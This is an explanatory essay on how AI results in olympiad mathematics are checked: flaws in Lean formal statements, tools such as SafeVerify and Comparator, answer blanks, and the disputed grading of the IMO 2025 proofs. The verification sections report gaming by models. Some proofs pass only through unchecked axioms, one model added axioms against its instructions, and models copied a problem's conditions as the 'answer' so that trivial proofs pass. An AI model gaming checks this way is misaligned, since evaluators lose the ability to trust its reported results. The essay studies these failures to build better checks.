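On July 16, 2025, Myers posted his versions of that year's problems. In *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025), he wrote that developers who reported Lean results without a common version would have "earned criticism for evading comparability". Jason Rute replied the next day that he doubted Numina would use Myers's statements. Numina was the only group that had publicly said it would take part. In November, Myers reported in *formal-imo (discussion)* (Myers, 2025) that none of the groups working on the problems in Lean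 had used the organizers' version. They either had not known about it or had wanted to write their own.

Myers's case for a shared version of each problem is strongest when the goal is to compare systems. Without one, a group can still show that its system proved a faithful version of a problem, provided someone checks that version. Myers himself says that a practical research assistant should cope with statements in many styles, and that developers could test a system on both their own version and the shared one to see how much the difference matters.

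### Mistakes that appear when someone writes a solution

In August 2024, Myers warned in Wieser's thread that formal statements without solutions have "a significant chance of containing mistakes" that writing a solution would have revealed. When people translate a known argument into Lean, each step has to fit the formal statement, so a mistake in the statement tends to show up as a step that fails or a case that is suspiciously easy. In the floor problem, for example, someone following the official solution would find that negative numbers need no argument.

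A proof that an AI system finds by itself is a weaker test of whether the Lean statement matches the exam problem. The system may have no human argument to follow, and its search may find an easy proof that works only because of a mistake in the statement.

Writing a solution takes much longer than writing a statement, so most statements go without this test. For a guessing game from 2012, Myers estimated an hour or two for the statement and probably several days for the solution. When he released his Lean versions of the 2024 shortlist in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments* (Myers, 2025), he included only a couple of complete solutions and warned that he had not carefully checked the statements. As a quicker safeguard, he suggests checklists of common mistakes and having several people compare each other's statements with the original, word by word and in both directions.

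Adding a solution can also introduce a mistake into the formal statement. Problem 1 from 2023 asks for all composite numbers for which every three consecutive divisors satisfy a certain condition. When Compfiles added a solution, the word "composite" was dropped from the formal statement. A prime has only two divisors, so it satisfies the condition automatically, and the answer now included primes. Myers noticed, and David Renshaw, who maintains Compfiles, restored the word. Renshaw remarked that the change had made the problem neater, but that it was no longer quite the problem the students had received.

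### Gaps in the collections

Some errors don't matter mathematically. Myers found that the Compfiles version of Problem 5 from 2020, which concerns cards with numbers on them, did not require a pair to consist of two different cards or a collection to contain at least one card. It is easy to prove that this version is equivalent to the original, but Renshaw corrected it anyway.

A translation can also be faithful to a text that is itself wrong. Most of the pre-2006 papers on the IMO's website are retyped versions, and some differ from what contestants saw. Problem 5 from 1971 asks for a proof that a finite set of points with a certain property exists. The word "non-empty" appears in the original paper but not in the retyped version, so the empty set solves the retyped problem at once. The omission goes back at least to a book from 1978. The retyped Problem 3 from 1981 has cubes where the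 original has squares, and one part of Problem 3 from 1982 lacks the words "for all n". According to Google's notes on formal-imo, the benchmark used to test AlphaProof, the copies its English texts derive from frequently contradict each other.

Formal-imo aims to cover all past IMO problems outside geometry, but it has only a placeholder for the statement of the 2012 guessing game. Wieser explained that the team had decided a correct version was not worth the time, and that the paper marks the problem as not formalized. He thought it was the only such entry. A missing problem is less harmful than a misstated one because it can't produce a false success, but leaving out the problems that are hardest to state can still distort a benchmark.

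Mathlib lacks definitions that many olympiad geometry problems need. Myers lists 32 geometry problems from 2006 to 2025, and 18 of them need at least one definition that he thinks Mathlib should have but doesn't. Angle bisectors, arcs of circles and convex polygons account for most of the gaps. A benchmark made only from the other 14 problems would favour concepts that Mathlib's contributors had already defined.

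When Mathlib lacks a concept, an author can define it just for one problem, but a reviewer then has to check that definition too. Myers prefers to add standard concepts to Mathlib, where other people review them and use them in other proofs. Mathlib had all the definitions needed for Problem 2 of 2025, including some about tangency that he had added during the previous year.

### Equivalent statements can differ in difficulty

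Two Lean statements of a problem can be logically equivalent and still give the solver different amounts of work. Problem 1 of the 2025 olympiad asks about sets of lines that cover certain points in the plane. The Compfiles entry by Myers and Zhu defines a line as a one-dimensional subspace of the Euclidean plane, which is close to how a mathematician would understand the word. ByteDance's statement treats vertical lines separately and describes the others as functions.

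Jakob von Raumer, who was trying to write a solution by hand from Myers's version, thought the split into functions and vertical lines "might actually be the best choice here". His *IMO 2025 P1* (2025) suggests why. He needed a basic fact that turns "this point lies on the line through these two points" into an equation in coordinates, and couldn't find it in Mathlib. A solver who starts with functions has such an equation from the beginning. The geometric version requires extra work that has little to do with the idea of the problem and that students would not have to write down.

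A formal statement can also contain a hint. Olympiad problems often use the year as a number, as the Turbo problem does with its 2024 rows. If the formal version has N + 2 rows instead, it suggests that the exact number doesn't matter and that the solver might try induction on N. Marcelo Fornet raised this concern in the discussion of the conventions. Myers agreed that a problem given on its own should keep the original numbers, although a general N is often more convenient in a file that also contains the solution.

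Splitting a problem into parts also reveals something about it. Formal-imo has separate theorems for the parts of some problems so that a system can earn partial credit. For example, a question about a set of solutions can become two theorems, one that everything in the set is a solution and one that nothing else is. Lean can check each part, but a person decides where to split the problem and how much each part is worth. In the floor problem, the first theorem would be the line of algebra and the second would be nearly the whole problem.

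Myers points out that an AI system given a shared statement can still translate the problem into a more convenient form, as long as it proves that the two versions are equivalent. For example, it could solve the problem in terms of functions and vertical lines, then derive the official theorem from that result. Lean would check the derivation, so nobody would have to judge whether the system's version was fair.

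### Checking the file against the statement

Even when everyone agrees on the formal statement, a developer's file that compiles without warnings proves only the theorems it contains, and these may not include the one the examiner set. In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* (Patel, 2025), Nehal Patel asked other Lean users how to rule this out. His example was Claude's proof of a 1968 IMO problem. Claude had reordered parts of the file and added lemmas, which is normal, but Patel wanted to be sure that the theorem itself hadn't changed.

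The Lean Language Reference recommends treating an unreviewed AI proof as suspiciously as a deliberate attempt to mislead. This is sensible even if the system has no intention to deceive, because a search that counts any accepted file as a success may find one that passes for the wrong reason.

Lean users pointed Patel to *SafeVerify*, a program that compares two compiled files. The target file contains the official statement with its `sorry`, and the submission should contain the proof. SafeVerify first runs the contents of both files through the kernel again, so it does not rely on the original compilation having gone correctly. For every theorem and definition in the target, it then looks for one in the submission with the same name and type. A theorem's type is its statement, so a changed assumption or conclusion causes a failure. Definitions must also have the same content, except where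 the target leaves a blank for the solver.

SafeVerify then checks which axioms the submission depends on. Mathematicians using Lean routinely rely on three standard ones. The first makes logically equivalent statements equal, and the second lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third concerns quotients, in which related things count as the same. SafeVerify rejects a submission that depends on any other axiom, including the one that `sorry` adds. This check is needed because a file can assume the hard part of a problem as an axiom and still compile.

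Patel found that these checks make a practical difference. Among proofs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for several benchmarks, 234 compiled without a `sorry`, but only 203 passed SafeVerify. For GPT-5.1-Codex the numbers were 92 and 90, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 they were 45 and 39. In one sample of 50 problems from miniF2F, Opus had 45 proofs that compiled and 34 that passed, so checking only whether the file compiled would have given it a score of 90% instead of 68%.

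Most of the failures came from `native_decide`, not from false theorems. This tactic runs a calculation as an ordinary compiled program and adds the result as an axiom. This is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the kernel then accepts the result without checking it. Some uses were harmless, such as the claim that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. At the other extreme, one problem from the Putnam, an American university contest, was to count the pairs of subsets of the numbers from 1 to 10 that satisfy a certain condition. The model's whole proof was an instruction to check all of the pairs, about a million.

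Patel felt that using brute force this way was not really fair play, because contestants couldn't do it. But SafeVerify rejects the proof only because of the axiom. If the kernel could complete the same calculation, SafeVerify would accept the proof. Someone has to decide which axioms to permit, and organizers who also want to ban exhaustive searches need a separate rule.

Sonnet also occasionally added its own axioms, against its instructions. This would be more serious in a contest, because an added axiom can include the claim that needs proof.

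Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, later produced a stricter tool called *Comparator*, with advice from the team behind the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of prize competitions for AI systems. It performs the strictest check in the Lean manual. Comparator has much the same purpose as SafeVerify but takes more precautions with a file from an untrusted source. Compiling a Lean file can run other code, so Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer. It also compares the definitions behind the two statements, because a theorem can look the same on the page while one of its terms has a different meaning. If the user adds the second kernel, nanoda, which other programmers wrote in Rust, a bug would have to affect both kernels to let a false proof through.

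Developers already use such tools to support their claims. Axiom Math's system solved eight of the twelve problems on the 2025 Putnam by the end of the contest and the other four in the following days. According to *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026), the company reported that SafeVerify had verified the Lean solutions. Axiom Math also offers its own checker, described in *verify proof*, which compares a proof and its definitions with a given formal statement.

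These tools can also reject correct proofs. Rute warned Patel that all of them sometimes fail a file over a trivial difference, and Wieser added that the same text can produce slightly different internal code in two files. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure. When a tool rejects a proof, someone may need to check whether the theorem changed or only its internal form.

### What is left to trust, and to read

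The Lean manual lists several things that a user must still trust after Comparator accepts a proof. Lean's logic must be consistent, Comparator must work as intended, the sandbox must hold, and the kernels must not share a bug. The kernel bug of July 2026 shows that these worries are not purely theoretical, but the assumptions are the same for every problem, and many people have reason to test them. The manual also lists an assumption that changes with each problem, which is that whoever wrote the official statement made no mistake. A second kernel would not catch such a mistake, because it would check the same wrong theorem.

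Anyone with a computer and the right software versions can run the checker, including a rival developer or a reader who knows no mathematics. Comparing the Lean statement with the exam paper requires someone who understands the problem and knows how Lean treats floors, subtraction and division. Far fewer people can do this, but they have much less to read because they can skip the proof. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* similarly said that if a stranger sent her a formal proof, she or any other reader would need to understand only the terms in the theorem's statement.

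Checking the statement instead of the proof can save a reviewer a great deal of reading. In February 2026, a Lean user posted a proof of Problem 6 from 2025 that runs to about 4,700 lines (lean-tom, 2026, *Formalization of IMO 2025 P6 (the Matilda problem)*). Nobody has to follow those lines to know whether the proof is correct. The theorem in the Compfiles version of Problem 1 from the same year takes up about six lines, plus a definition of a sunny line. Each of those lines needs close attention, since a single plus sign was enough to spoil the floor problem. A game such as Turbo's also needs more definitions. But once a reviewer has checked a statement, they can rely on it for every later proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The developers lost part of this advantage in 2025 by writing their own versions, because a reader comparing their results had to check each version separately.

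## Who decides what counts as an answer when a problem says "determine"?

Many olympiad problems ask contestants to determine something, such as all numbers with a certain property, so even a carefully checked Lean statement has to leave a blank for the answer. Once the solver fills it, Lean checks the proof of the resulting claim, but it has no rule for deciding whether what the solver entered answers the question. All three problems that AlphaProof solved in 2024 had such a blank, and so did all five non-geometry problems in 2025, as Myers noted when he posted his versions.

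### Two fillings for one blank

Myers's conventions put the answer in a separate definition, which the theorem then mentions. In that style, Problem 1 from 2024 looks like this:

```lean
def answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The solver has to replace both placeholders. AlphaProof's answer, in this format, was the set of even integers:

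```lean
def answer : Set ℝ := {α | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}
```

The proof then has to contain the whole argument about floors and remainders. But a solver could also copy the condition from the theorem:

```lean
def answer : Set ℝ :=
  {α | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋}
```

Now the theorem states that a set equals itself, and `rfl` proves it in one step. The kernel accepts the proof, but it would earn no points at the IMO. Myers illustrates the same trick with an invented problem dated 1637, which asks for the exponents n such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. To justify the answer {1, 2}, a solver would have to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but a solver who copies the condition as the answer needs only `rfl`.

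A stricter kernel wouldn't help reject answers that merely copy the problem's condition. If the theorem is true, the answer and the condition describe the same set, so a good answer differs from a copied one only in how the solver has written the set down.

In *The set of all even numbers*, AaronHu (2024) asked other Lean users whether the AI or a person had come up with the even integers as the answer. The Lean expert Mario Carneiro replied by asking what prevented the AI from restating the problem's condition as its answer. Wieser asked in turn what prevents a human contestant from doing so. In practice, coordinators reject such an answer and hardly need a rule for it, because it plainly repeats the question.

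Some answers fall in between. For an integer α, the sum in Problem 1 is αn(n + 1)/2, so a solver could answer "the integers α for which α(n + 1)/2 is an integer for every positive n". These are the even integers, and most of the work in the proof would still be ruling out every α that isn't an integer. A marker would probably want the solver to simplify the answer to "the even integers", but how far an answer must be simplified is a matter of judgment.

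### "The least such c"

In Problem 6, an answer that only copied the problem's condition would still leave the solver with some real work. The problem is about functions f from the rational numbers to themselves such that, for every x and y, at least one of the equations f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y and f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y) holds. These functions are called aquaesulian in the exam paper, as Chen reproduces it. Contestants must show that some integer c bounds the number of different values of f(r) + f(−r) for every such function, and find the smallest possible c, which is 2.

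In the Lean version, the solver puts an integer in the blank and proves that it is the least element of the set of all valid bounds. A solver could fill the blank with `sInf` of that set, Mathlib's expression for the greatest lower bound, which amounts to writing "the least such c". For integers, this is the least element as long as the set isn't empty and has a lower bound. The second condition is easy to prove, because the function f(x) = x is aquaesulian and its only value of f(r) + f(−r) is 0, so no c below 1 can be a bound. The solver would still have to prove that some finite bound exists, so that the set isn't empty.

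A solver could therefore prove a bound of 1,000 without lowering it to 2 or finding a function that shows 1 is too small. One such function is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, for which f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is an integer and −2 otherwise. The kernel would accept the proof as complete, although the exam paper asked for the smallest bound as well as a proof that one exists.

### True or false

*PutnamBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 640 theorems from the Putnam, formalized in Lean and other proof assistants. Some of its problems ask whether a statement is true, so there are only two possible answers. But in the original format the solver filled in a proposition and proved it equivalent to the statement, which meant that copying the statement was enough to pass.

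When Tsoukalas presented *PutnamBench* (2024) to Lean users, the mathematician Adam Topaz pointed this out. He first suggested asking for a Boolean value, true or false, then found that Lean can convert any proposition into one. In a lemma he named `million_bucks_please`, he filled the blank with the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem with a million-dollar prize, and a single tactic proved that the hypothesis was equivalent to his "answer".

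Carneiro replied that the solver has to write the literal word `True` or `False`, not an expression that turns out to equal one of them. Anyone can prove that the Riemann hypothesis is either true or false, but Carneiro's rule requires the solver to choose one and prove it, which would earn the million-dollar prize. A program can enforce this rule by inspecting the expression before the kernel checks the proof.

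### Hundreds of guesses

AlphaProof relied on a language model to guess the answers. According to the *Nature* paper on the system, as a reader quoted it in Wieser's discussion thread, the developers queried the public model Gemini 1.5 Pro for hundreds of candidate answers. Gemini could run Python code, for example to try small cases, and its prompt included hand-written examples. Gemini found the correct answers to Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6, but AlphaProof never proved the one to Problem 5.

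Gowers, one of the two scorers, explained on Twitter that the system had produced several hundred guesses, many of them equivalent. It eliminated many with easy counterexamples, as a reader also reported in Wieser's thread on the results, and then worked on a short list. For Problem 1, α = 1 rules out the guess "all integers", and α = 2 rules out "only 0".

Some wrong guesses are harder to rule out. In Problem 6, a function with two values rules out the answer 1. But 3 is a valid bound, so to show that it isn't the least, AlphaProof would have to prove that 2 is also a bound, which is a large part of the problem.

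Gemini's guesses didn't have to be reliable, because Lean filtered them. A wrong answer could waste computing time but could not lead to a false theorem. For the same reason, nobody had to grade Gemini's reasoning, which might have been part of the argument in a prose solution.

The extra code that Wieser mentioned stopped AlphaProof from changing the type of the equation. He gives an example in AaronHu's thread. If a program just pasted in text, it could replace the blank with `Int`, Lean's type of integers. The equation could then become a claim that two types are equal, which is a different question that Lean's logic can neither prove nor disprove. However, a copied condition has the right type, so this restriction alone would not exclude it. The examples in Gemini's prompt presumably showed what a proper answer looks like, and the scorers could see that the final answers were proper.

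The published files confused some readers because the finished theorem for Problem 6 already contains the answer, 2. The agent itself generated the answers and put them into Lean, according to a note Google DeepMind published with the proofs, quoted in Myers's thread on the 2025 problems. Google DeepMind also credits separate leaders for its "informal systems such as final answer determination". On the day of the announcement, Heather Macbeth asked in Wieser's thread whether the developers had used "easy mode", in which the statement includes the answer. Buzzard replied that they had used "hard mode", and that otherwise he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds". Myers prefers to call hard mode standard mode, since contestants never get the answer.

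### Supplied answers and found answers

Most benchmarks for Lean provers have used easy mode. PutnamBench was built for both modes, with the answer in a separate definition, but Tsoukalas and his colleagues filled in the correct answers before they ran their first tests. They knew of no open-source system that tried to both find an answer and prove it. Even with the answers supplied, the provers of the time solved only one of the 640 problems in Lean. The benchmark's website has separate leaderboards for results with and without the answers. In July 2025 a reader of Myers's thread observed that many systems appeared on the leaderboard with answers and none on the one without.

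Models had already been tested on CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, with the answers left blank for them to fill in. Rute mentioned in the same thread that the CombiBench leaderboard included general language models as well as Kimina-Prover Preview, a model trained to write Lean proofs. The preview model had no special training in filling in answers, but its successor, Kimina-Prover, was trained to work out an answer and then prove it in a single response.

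*Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison. In their system, a general language model, GPT-OSS-120B, first solves the problem in ordinary language and checks its own work up to 30 times. It then writes its answer into the Lean statement and passes the completed statement to a specialized prover, Goedel-Prover-V2. The researchers also gave the prover the statement with the blank still in it. The table compares these results with the same prover's results in easy mode, with 32 attempts per problem. FIMO is a set of problems from IMO shortlists.

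| Benchmark | Problems | With an answer to find | Correct answers found | Solved, answers supplied | Solved, language model finds answers | Solved, prover fills the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 660 | 340 | 293 | 43 | 36 | 23 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 45 | 32 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| miniF2F | 244 | 197 | 197 | 215 | 201 | 57 |
| FIMO | 149 | 70 | 43 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

With a capable language model to find the answers, the system solved only a few fewer problems when the answer was left blank. Of the 36 PutnamBench problems it solved, 19 had an answer to find and 17 did not, which is between 5% and 6% of each kind. The prover was the weak part, proving only 19 of the 340 claims even though the language model had the right answer for 293. On its own, the prover did much worse on miniF2F, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a lack of training on such problems.

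The 86% rate of correct answers on PutnamBench may overstate the models' ability, because the problems and solutions have been online for years and the researchers could not rule out that the models had trained on them. AlphaProof's four correct answers in 2024 are better evidence in this respect because the problems were new, but Gemini had hundreds of guesses at each.

Being given the answer also helps more with some problems than with others. In Problem 2 from 2024, the only solution is the pair (1, 1), an obvious first guess, so knowing it helps little. In the Turbo problem, the grid has 2,022 monsters, so it may seem that the snail needs a great many attempts. A solver who knows that the answer is three can stop trying to prove that Turbo needs hundreds and look for a strategy that works in three.

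Supplying the answer can also make it easier to leave out half the problem. A 1962 IMO problem is to find all real x that satisfy an inequality with square roots. The version that Liu and colleagues found in miniF2F required only a proof that every solution lies in a certain interval, not that every number in the interval is a solution. In their corrected version, the solver must fill in a set and prove that it equals the set of solutions, which requires proving both directions.

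### The leaderboards now

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported solving 36 PutnamBench problems without supplied answers, to their knowledge the first public result of this kind. On CombiBench, they solved nine problems with the self-checking step and ten without it. Kimina-Prover Preview solved eight when they reran it.

In March 2025, when Tsoukalas posted an update, the best system had solved eight of PutnamBench's 657 problems. Logical Intelligence's Aleph prover has since solved all 672 problems in the current version, and it was first on the leaderboard on August 25, 2026. Its proofs took about six hours and cost $74 on average, and the most expensive cost $1,469.

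A perfect score with the answers supplied means that a system can prove every claim in the benchmark. If the blanks are left open, it also means that the system can work out what to claim, and that a person or program has accepted several hundred answers as real answers. The choice of mode probably affects scores less than it did in 2024, because language models have become so good at finding answers. But readers still need to know which mode a developer used, especially when comparing the result with a contestant's.

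### Ways to rule on an answer

When Liu and colleagues gave models a statement with an open blank, the models often copied the problem's conditions instead of solving it. The researchers had to remove these proofs by hand before counting the results.

One remedy is a list of permitted forms, such as the word `True` or `False`, an integer in digits, or a finite list of pairs. In AaronHu's thread, Myers thought this reasonable for Problems 2, 5 and 6 of 2024, where it is clear what a fully simplified answer looks like. He considered Problem 1 harder, because there are several sensible ways to write the even integers. Requiring a form can also reveal part of the answer. If Problem 2 required a finite list of pairs, the solver would learn that the list is finite, which a contestant has to discover. Nobody has a list of forms that works for every problem. Tsoukalas wrote that what counts as a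 closed form varies with the problem, and that he and his colleagues had not tried to define it.

Research problems can be even less clear. In Wieser's thread, Bhavik Mehta gave the example of an Erdős question worded "Determine f(m)", where the accepted solution gives bounds on the function rather than a complete description.

Another option is to compare the submission with a reference answer. An exact text comparison would reject "α = 2k for some integer k" if the reference says "α is an even integer". Accepting any answer that is provably equal to the reference would also accept a copy of the problem's own condition, since solving the problem means proving that the two are equal. A program could allow only equalities that a simple tactic can prove within a few seconds. This would probably accept the reworded answer and reject the copied condition, but someone would have to choose the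 tactic and the time limit, and an unusual but correct answer might fail. The method also requires the examiner to know the answer, so it can't be used for open problems.

Rute suggested in AaronHu's thread that a language model could be shown examples of good and bad answers, then decide whether a new answer is specific enough. This would be quick, because the model would only look at answers whose proofs had already passed Lean. But it brings back a model grader, even if the grader reads a line or two instead of a whole proof.

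Under Myers's conventions, a human reviewer decides whether a submitted answer is a real answer or a restatement of the problem. The organizers can then fill in the blank in the official statement with the approved answer and have a program check the submitted proof against it. Reviewing the answers to six olympiad problems takes minutes and requires much less expertise than marking a proof, although two reviewers might disagree about a half-simplified answer. Reviewing answers for the millions of statements that a system practises on would be impossible. Training has mostly avoided this difficulty, since Liu and colleagues know of no automatic translation method that leaves the answer blank.

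## How were the natural-language proofs of IMO 2025 graded?

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had scored 35 out of 42 at that year's IMO, with full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and none on Problem 6. Both models read the problems in English and answered in prose, so people had to check the proofs line by line, but nobody had to translate a problem into Lean or judge what a solver had put in a blank. IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists hired by OpenAI marked OpenAI's.

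### Two claims of 35 points

Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that IMO coordinators officially graded and certified the results by the same criteria they used for students. The model worked from the official problem text and finished within the contest's time limit. Google published the solutions with a statement from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the score of 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

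OpenAI used an unreleased experimental model. Alexander Wei, who led the three-person team, announced the result on July 19, two days before Google. According to his account, reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists independently marked each proof, and the score became final when all three agreed.

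The team gave more detail in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They waited until the students had finished and the problems were public, then started the model at about one in the morning. Out of curiosity, Wei watched its partial progress and checked the proofs by hand before sending them to the graders. His colleague Noam Brown said he could not follow the proofs himself.

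The team also considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs for readability, but posted the originals on GitHub for transparency. The originals are better for checking the marking, because a rewrite can fix a gap in an argument or introduce a new one. Some of the solutions run five to ten pages, Wei said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

| | Google | OpenAI |
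|---|---|---|
| Graders | IMO coordinators (number not stated) | Three former IMO medallists for each problem |
| Marking scheme | The same criteria as for students, according to Google | Not the IMO's official scheme |
| Who chose the script | Not stated | Not stated |
| Published | Final solutions | Final solutions, unedited |
| IMO's confirmation | Complete and correct solutions, 35 points | None |

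Neither company explained how it arrived at one script per problem. Deep Think explores and combines possible solutions before it gives a final answer, so at least part of the selection happens inside the system. But Google did not report whether its staff ran the system more than once per problem or, if they did, who chose between the results. Brown said OpenAI also used a lot of parallel computing, with several agents, but declined to give details of the techniques.

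There is some evidence that OpenAI's system could evaluate its own work. It used a great deal of computing on Problem 6 and then returned "no answer" instead of a plausible but wrong proof. A student would normally hand in whatever they had, in the hope of a point. The system still reached the gold threshold with 35 points, so leaving the problem unanswered didn't affect its medal result. However, the "no answer" doesn't settle how the team obtained the other five scripts.

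The equal scores are also less of a coincidence than they seem, because the exam had no problems of intermediate difficulty, so two systems of quite different strength could have earned the same score. Evan Chen, who coordinated Problem 3 that year and blogs as vEnhance, found the first five problems surprisingly accessible and the sixth brutal. Forty-five students tied on exactly 35 points.

### The marking scheme that outsiders do not have

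Joseph Myers anticipated the main objection to OpenAI's marking on June 28, before the contest. He wrote in Jiang's thread that a proper comparison with students requires the marking schemes used for students. The IMO does not publish these, so any developer who wanted an independent assessment should already have been talking to the organizers. Kevin Buzzard agreed in the same thread that coordinators, not the team that built the system, should mark such submissions. According to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected after the results that nobody had graded OpenAI's model by the official guidelines, so its claim to a gold medal could not be verified.

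A complete and correct proof earns seven points under any marking scheme, so the scheme's secrecy matters only if a proof has a flaw. But both systems scored 35, the minimum for gold, so a one-point deduction on any of the five solutions would have reduced the total to 34 and the medal to silver.

Problem 3 shows how such a point can depend on rules that outsiders can't see. It calls a function f from the positive integers to themselves "bonza" if f(a) divides

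bᵃ − f(b)^f(a)

for all positive integers a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest real number c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function and every n. The answer is 4. Half of the task is to show that nothing smaller will do, which requires a bonza function that reaches 4n for some n.

The function f is bonza if f(n) is 1 when n is odd, f(2) is 4, and f(n) is four times the largest power of 2 that divides n for every other even n. Then f(4) = 16, which is 4 × 4, as required. A natural attempt applies the rule for even numbers to n = 2 as well, which gives f(2) = 8. That function isn't bonza, because with a = b = 2 the definition requires 8 to divide 4 − 8⁸, and 8 divides 8⁸ but not 4. Changing f(2) to 4 fixes this without changing f(4), the only value the argument needs.

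This slip, a construction whose only mistake is f(2) = 8, is one of the cases Chen wished his group had put in the marking scheme. A marker outside the IMO might call it a small repairable error and give 6 points, or decide that a false example proves nothing and give much less. Chen regards marking schemes as internal and described this one only vaguely. Even an outsider who read it would still need to know how the coordinators had decided to treat the slip, because the scheme didn't mention it.

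The three medallists who graded OpenAI's proofs thought they contained nothing of this kind. Their judgment is good evidence, though not the same as coordination. OpenAI chose the graders, and its announcement gives their final agreement but not their initial scores. Three sevens given independently would be stronger evidence than three agreed after discussion. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reported that several people with inside knowledge of the process questioned the claim because the company had graded itself. That description is a little unfair, since the graders came from outside the company. The article also reported that OpenAI planned to publish its grading rubrics, which would show readers what standard the graders had applied. The proofs were public, so anyone could check them for gaps.

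### "Officially graded"

Some of the IMO's own graders were also unhappy with the other kind of claim. *IMO 2025* (2025) is a blog post by an Australian volunteer who helped with the problem setting and grading. The volunteer writes that one AI company announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. The volunteer also reports that straight afterwards, at a dinner for the contestants, employees of another company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

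The grader described claims that a model's solutions had been "officially graded" as "misrepresentations at best". The grader argued that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from a process endorsed by everyone responsible, including the people who led the problem setting and the coordination. The post does not name the companies, but Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both used the phrase "officially graded".

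Google can point to Dolinar, who confirmed the score in his own name. A couple of coordinators at a dinner could not have done that on the IMO's behalf. There are also signs of an advance arrangement. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), a long commentary on the two results, includes Mikhail Samin's report that the companies cooperating with the IMO on assessment met its representatives in person on July 16, three days before the closing ceremony.

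Both accounts could be accurate, because the IMO's president may have endorsed a result that coordinators had marked outside the usual procedure. Google's announcement gives the grading criteria but not the grading steps, so a reader can't tell how many coordinators read each proof, how long they had, or whether anyone compared the solutions with students' scripts.

A shorter grading procedure may be good enough for complete and clearly written proofs. Much of coordination is about giving the same marks for the same partial progress, and Google claimed no partial credit. The procedure still matters for the word "officially", which readers take to mean that a system was graded in the same way as the students.

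In July 2025, committee members of the International Olympiad in Informatics learned that AI companies would compete at their event. According to the minutes (IOI, 2025), one member gave a warning, citing the "immense backlash" at the IMO, where the main concerns included a lack of transparency.

### Invitations and embargoes

OpenAI says it stayed outside the official process because nobody offered it a suitable one. In Brown's account, which appears in Willison (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, the IMO emailed the company roughly two months before the contest about taking part in a formal version in Lean. The team declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language, and the IMO never approached it about a natural-language option.

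On the podcast, Brown and Wei said they avoided Lean because they wanted methods for tasks that are hard to verify. Testing in Lean would have removed that difficulty. Wei also argued that informal reasoning can deal with much more of the world than anyone can formalize. Neither thought their result showed that informal checking could replace formal checking, and Brown said that mathematicians get real value from Lean.

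Samin, however, quoted someone involved in the arrangements who expected that OpenAI could have joined the July 16 meeting if it had contacted the IMO beforehand and shown an interest in cooperating. This is compatible with Brown's account. The IMO seems not to have advertised a natural-language test to every company, but it did work with companies that wanted their prose solutions marked. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), Google entered officially but OpenAI did not.

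The two sides also disagree about when companies could announce their results. Samin reported that those at the meeting had agreed to wait until July 28. Brown said that an IMO board member had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, that OpenAI did, and that nobody asked for a later date. Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party and, with her permission, reported that the Jury and coordinators generally considered it rude and inappropriate to announce before the party. He added that coordinators generally wanted companies to wait at least a week after the ceremony. Google published on July 21, also before the 28th, but Hassabis said that it had permission by then, and Luong told Axios that the company had waited for the IMO to certify the results.

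Haste affects the quality of marking, so the dispute is not only about manners. A coordinator marking on someone else's laptop at a party would have had far less time than the ten hours Chen spent reading scripts in 2024, and could have consulted only other people at the party. In June, Myers had also warned that early announcements would come while many of the people best able to comment were still at the IMO or travelling home from Australia.

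### What the IMO was willing to confirm

The IMO set out its position in a statement on the closing day, which a reader copied into Jiang's thread. For the first time, a selection of AI companies had presented their work to students at an olympiad fringe event. They had also privately tested unreleased models on the problems. The statement includes Dolinar's warning that the IMO could not validate the methods, computing or human involvement, or whether the results could be reproduced. But he added that "correct mathematical proofs, whether produced by the brightest students or AI models, are valid".

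The confirmation Google received was similarly limited. According to a note at the end of Luong and Lockhart's announcement, the IMO confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct, but its review did not cover the system, the processes or the underlying model. The IMO therefore vouched for the text of five proofs. Readers have Google's word that the system kept to the time limit and worked without tools or human help, just as they have OpenAI's word for its own system.

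The IMO can vouch for both a student's proof and how the student produced it, because invigilators watch the contestants. The organizers had no comparable way to observe a model running in a company's data centre. They could have asked for logs or sent an observer, but nothing in the closing statement suggests that they did.

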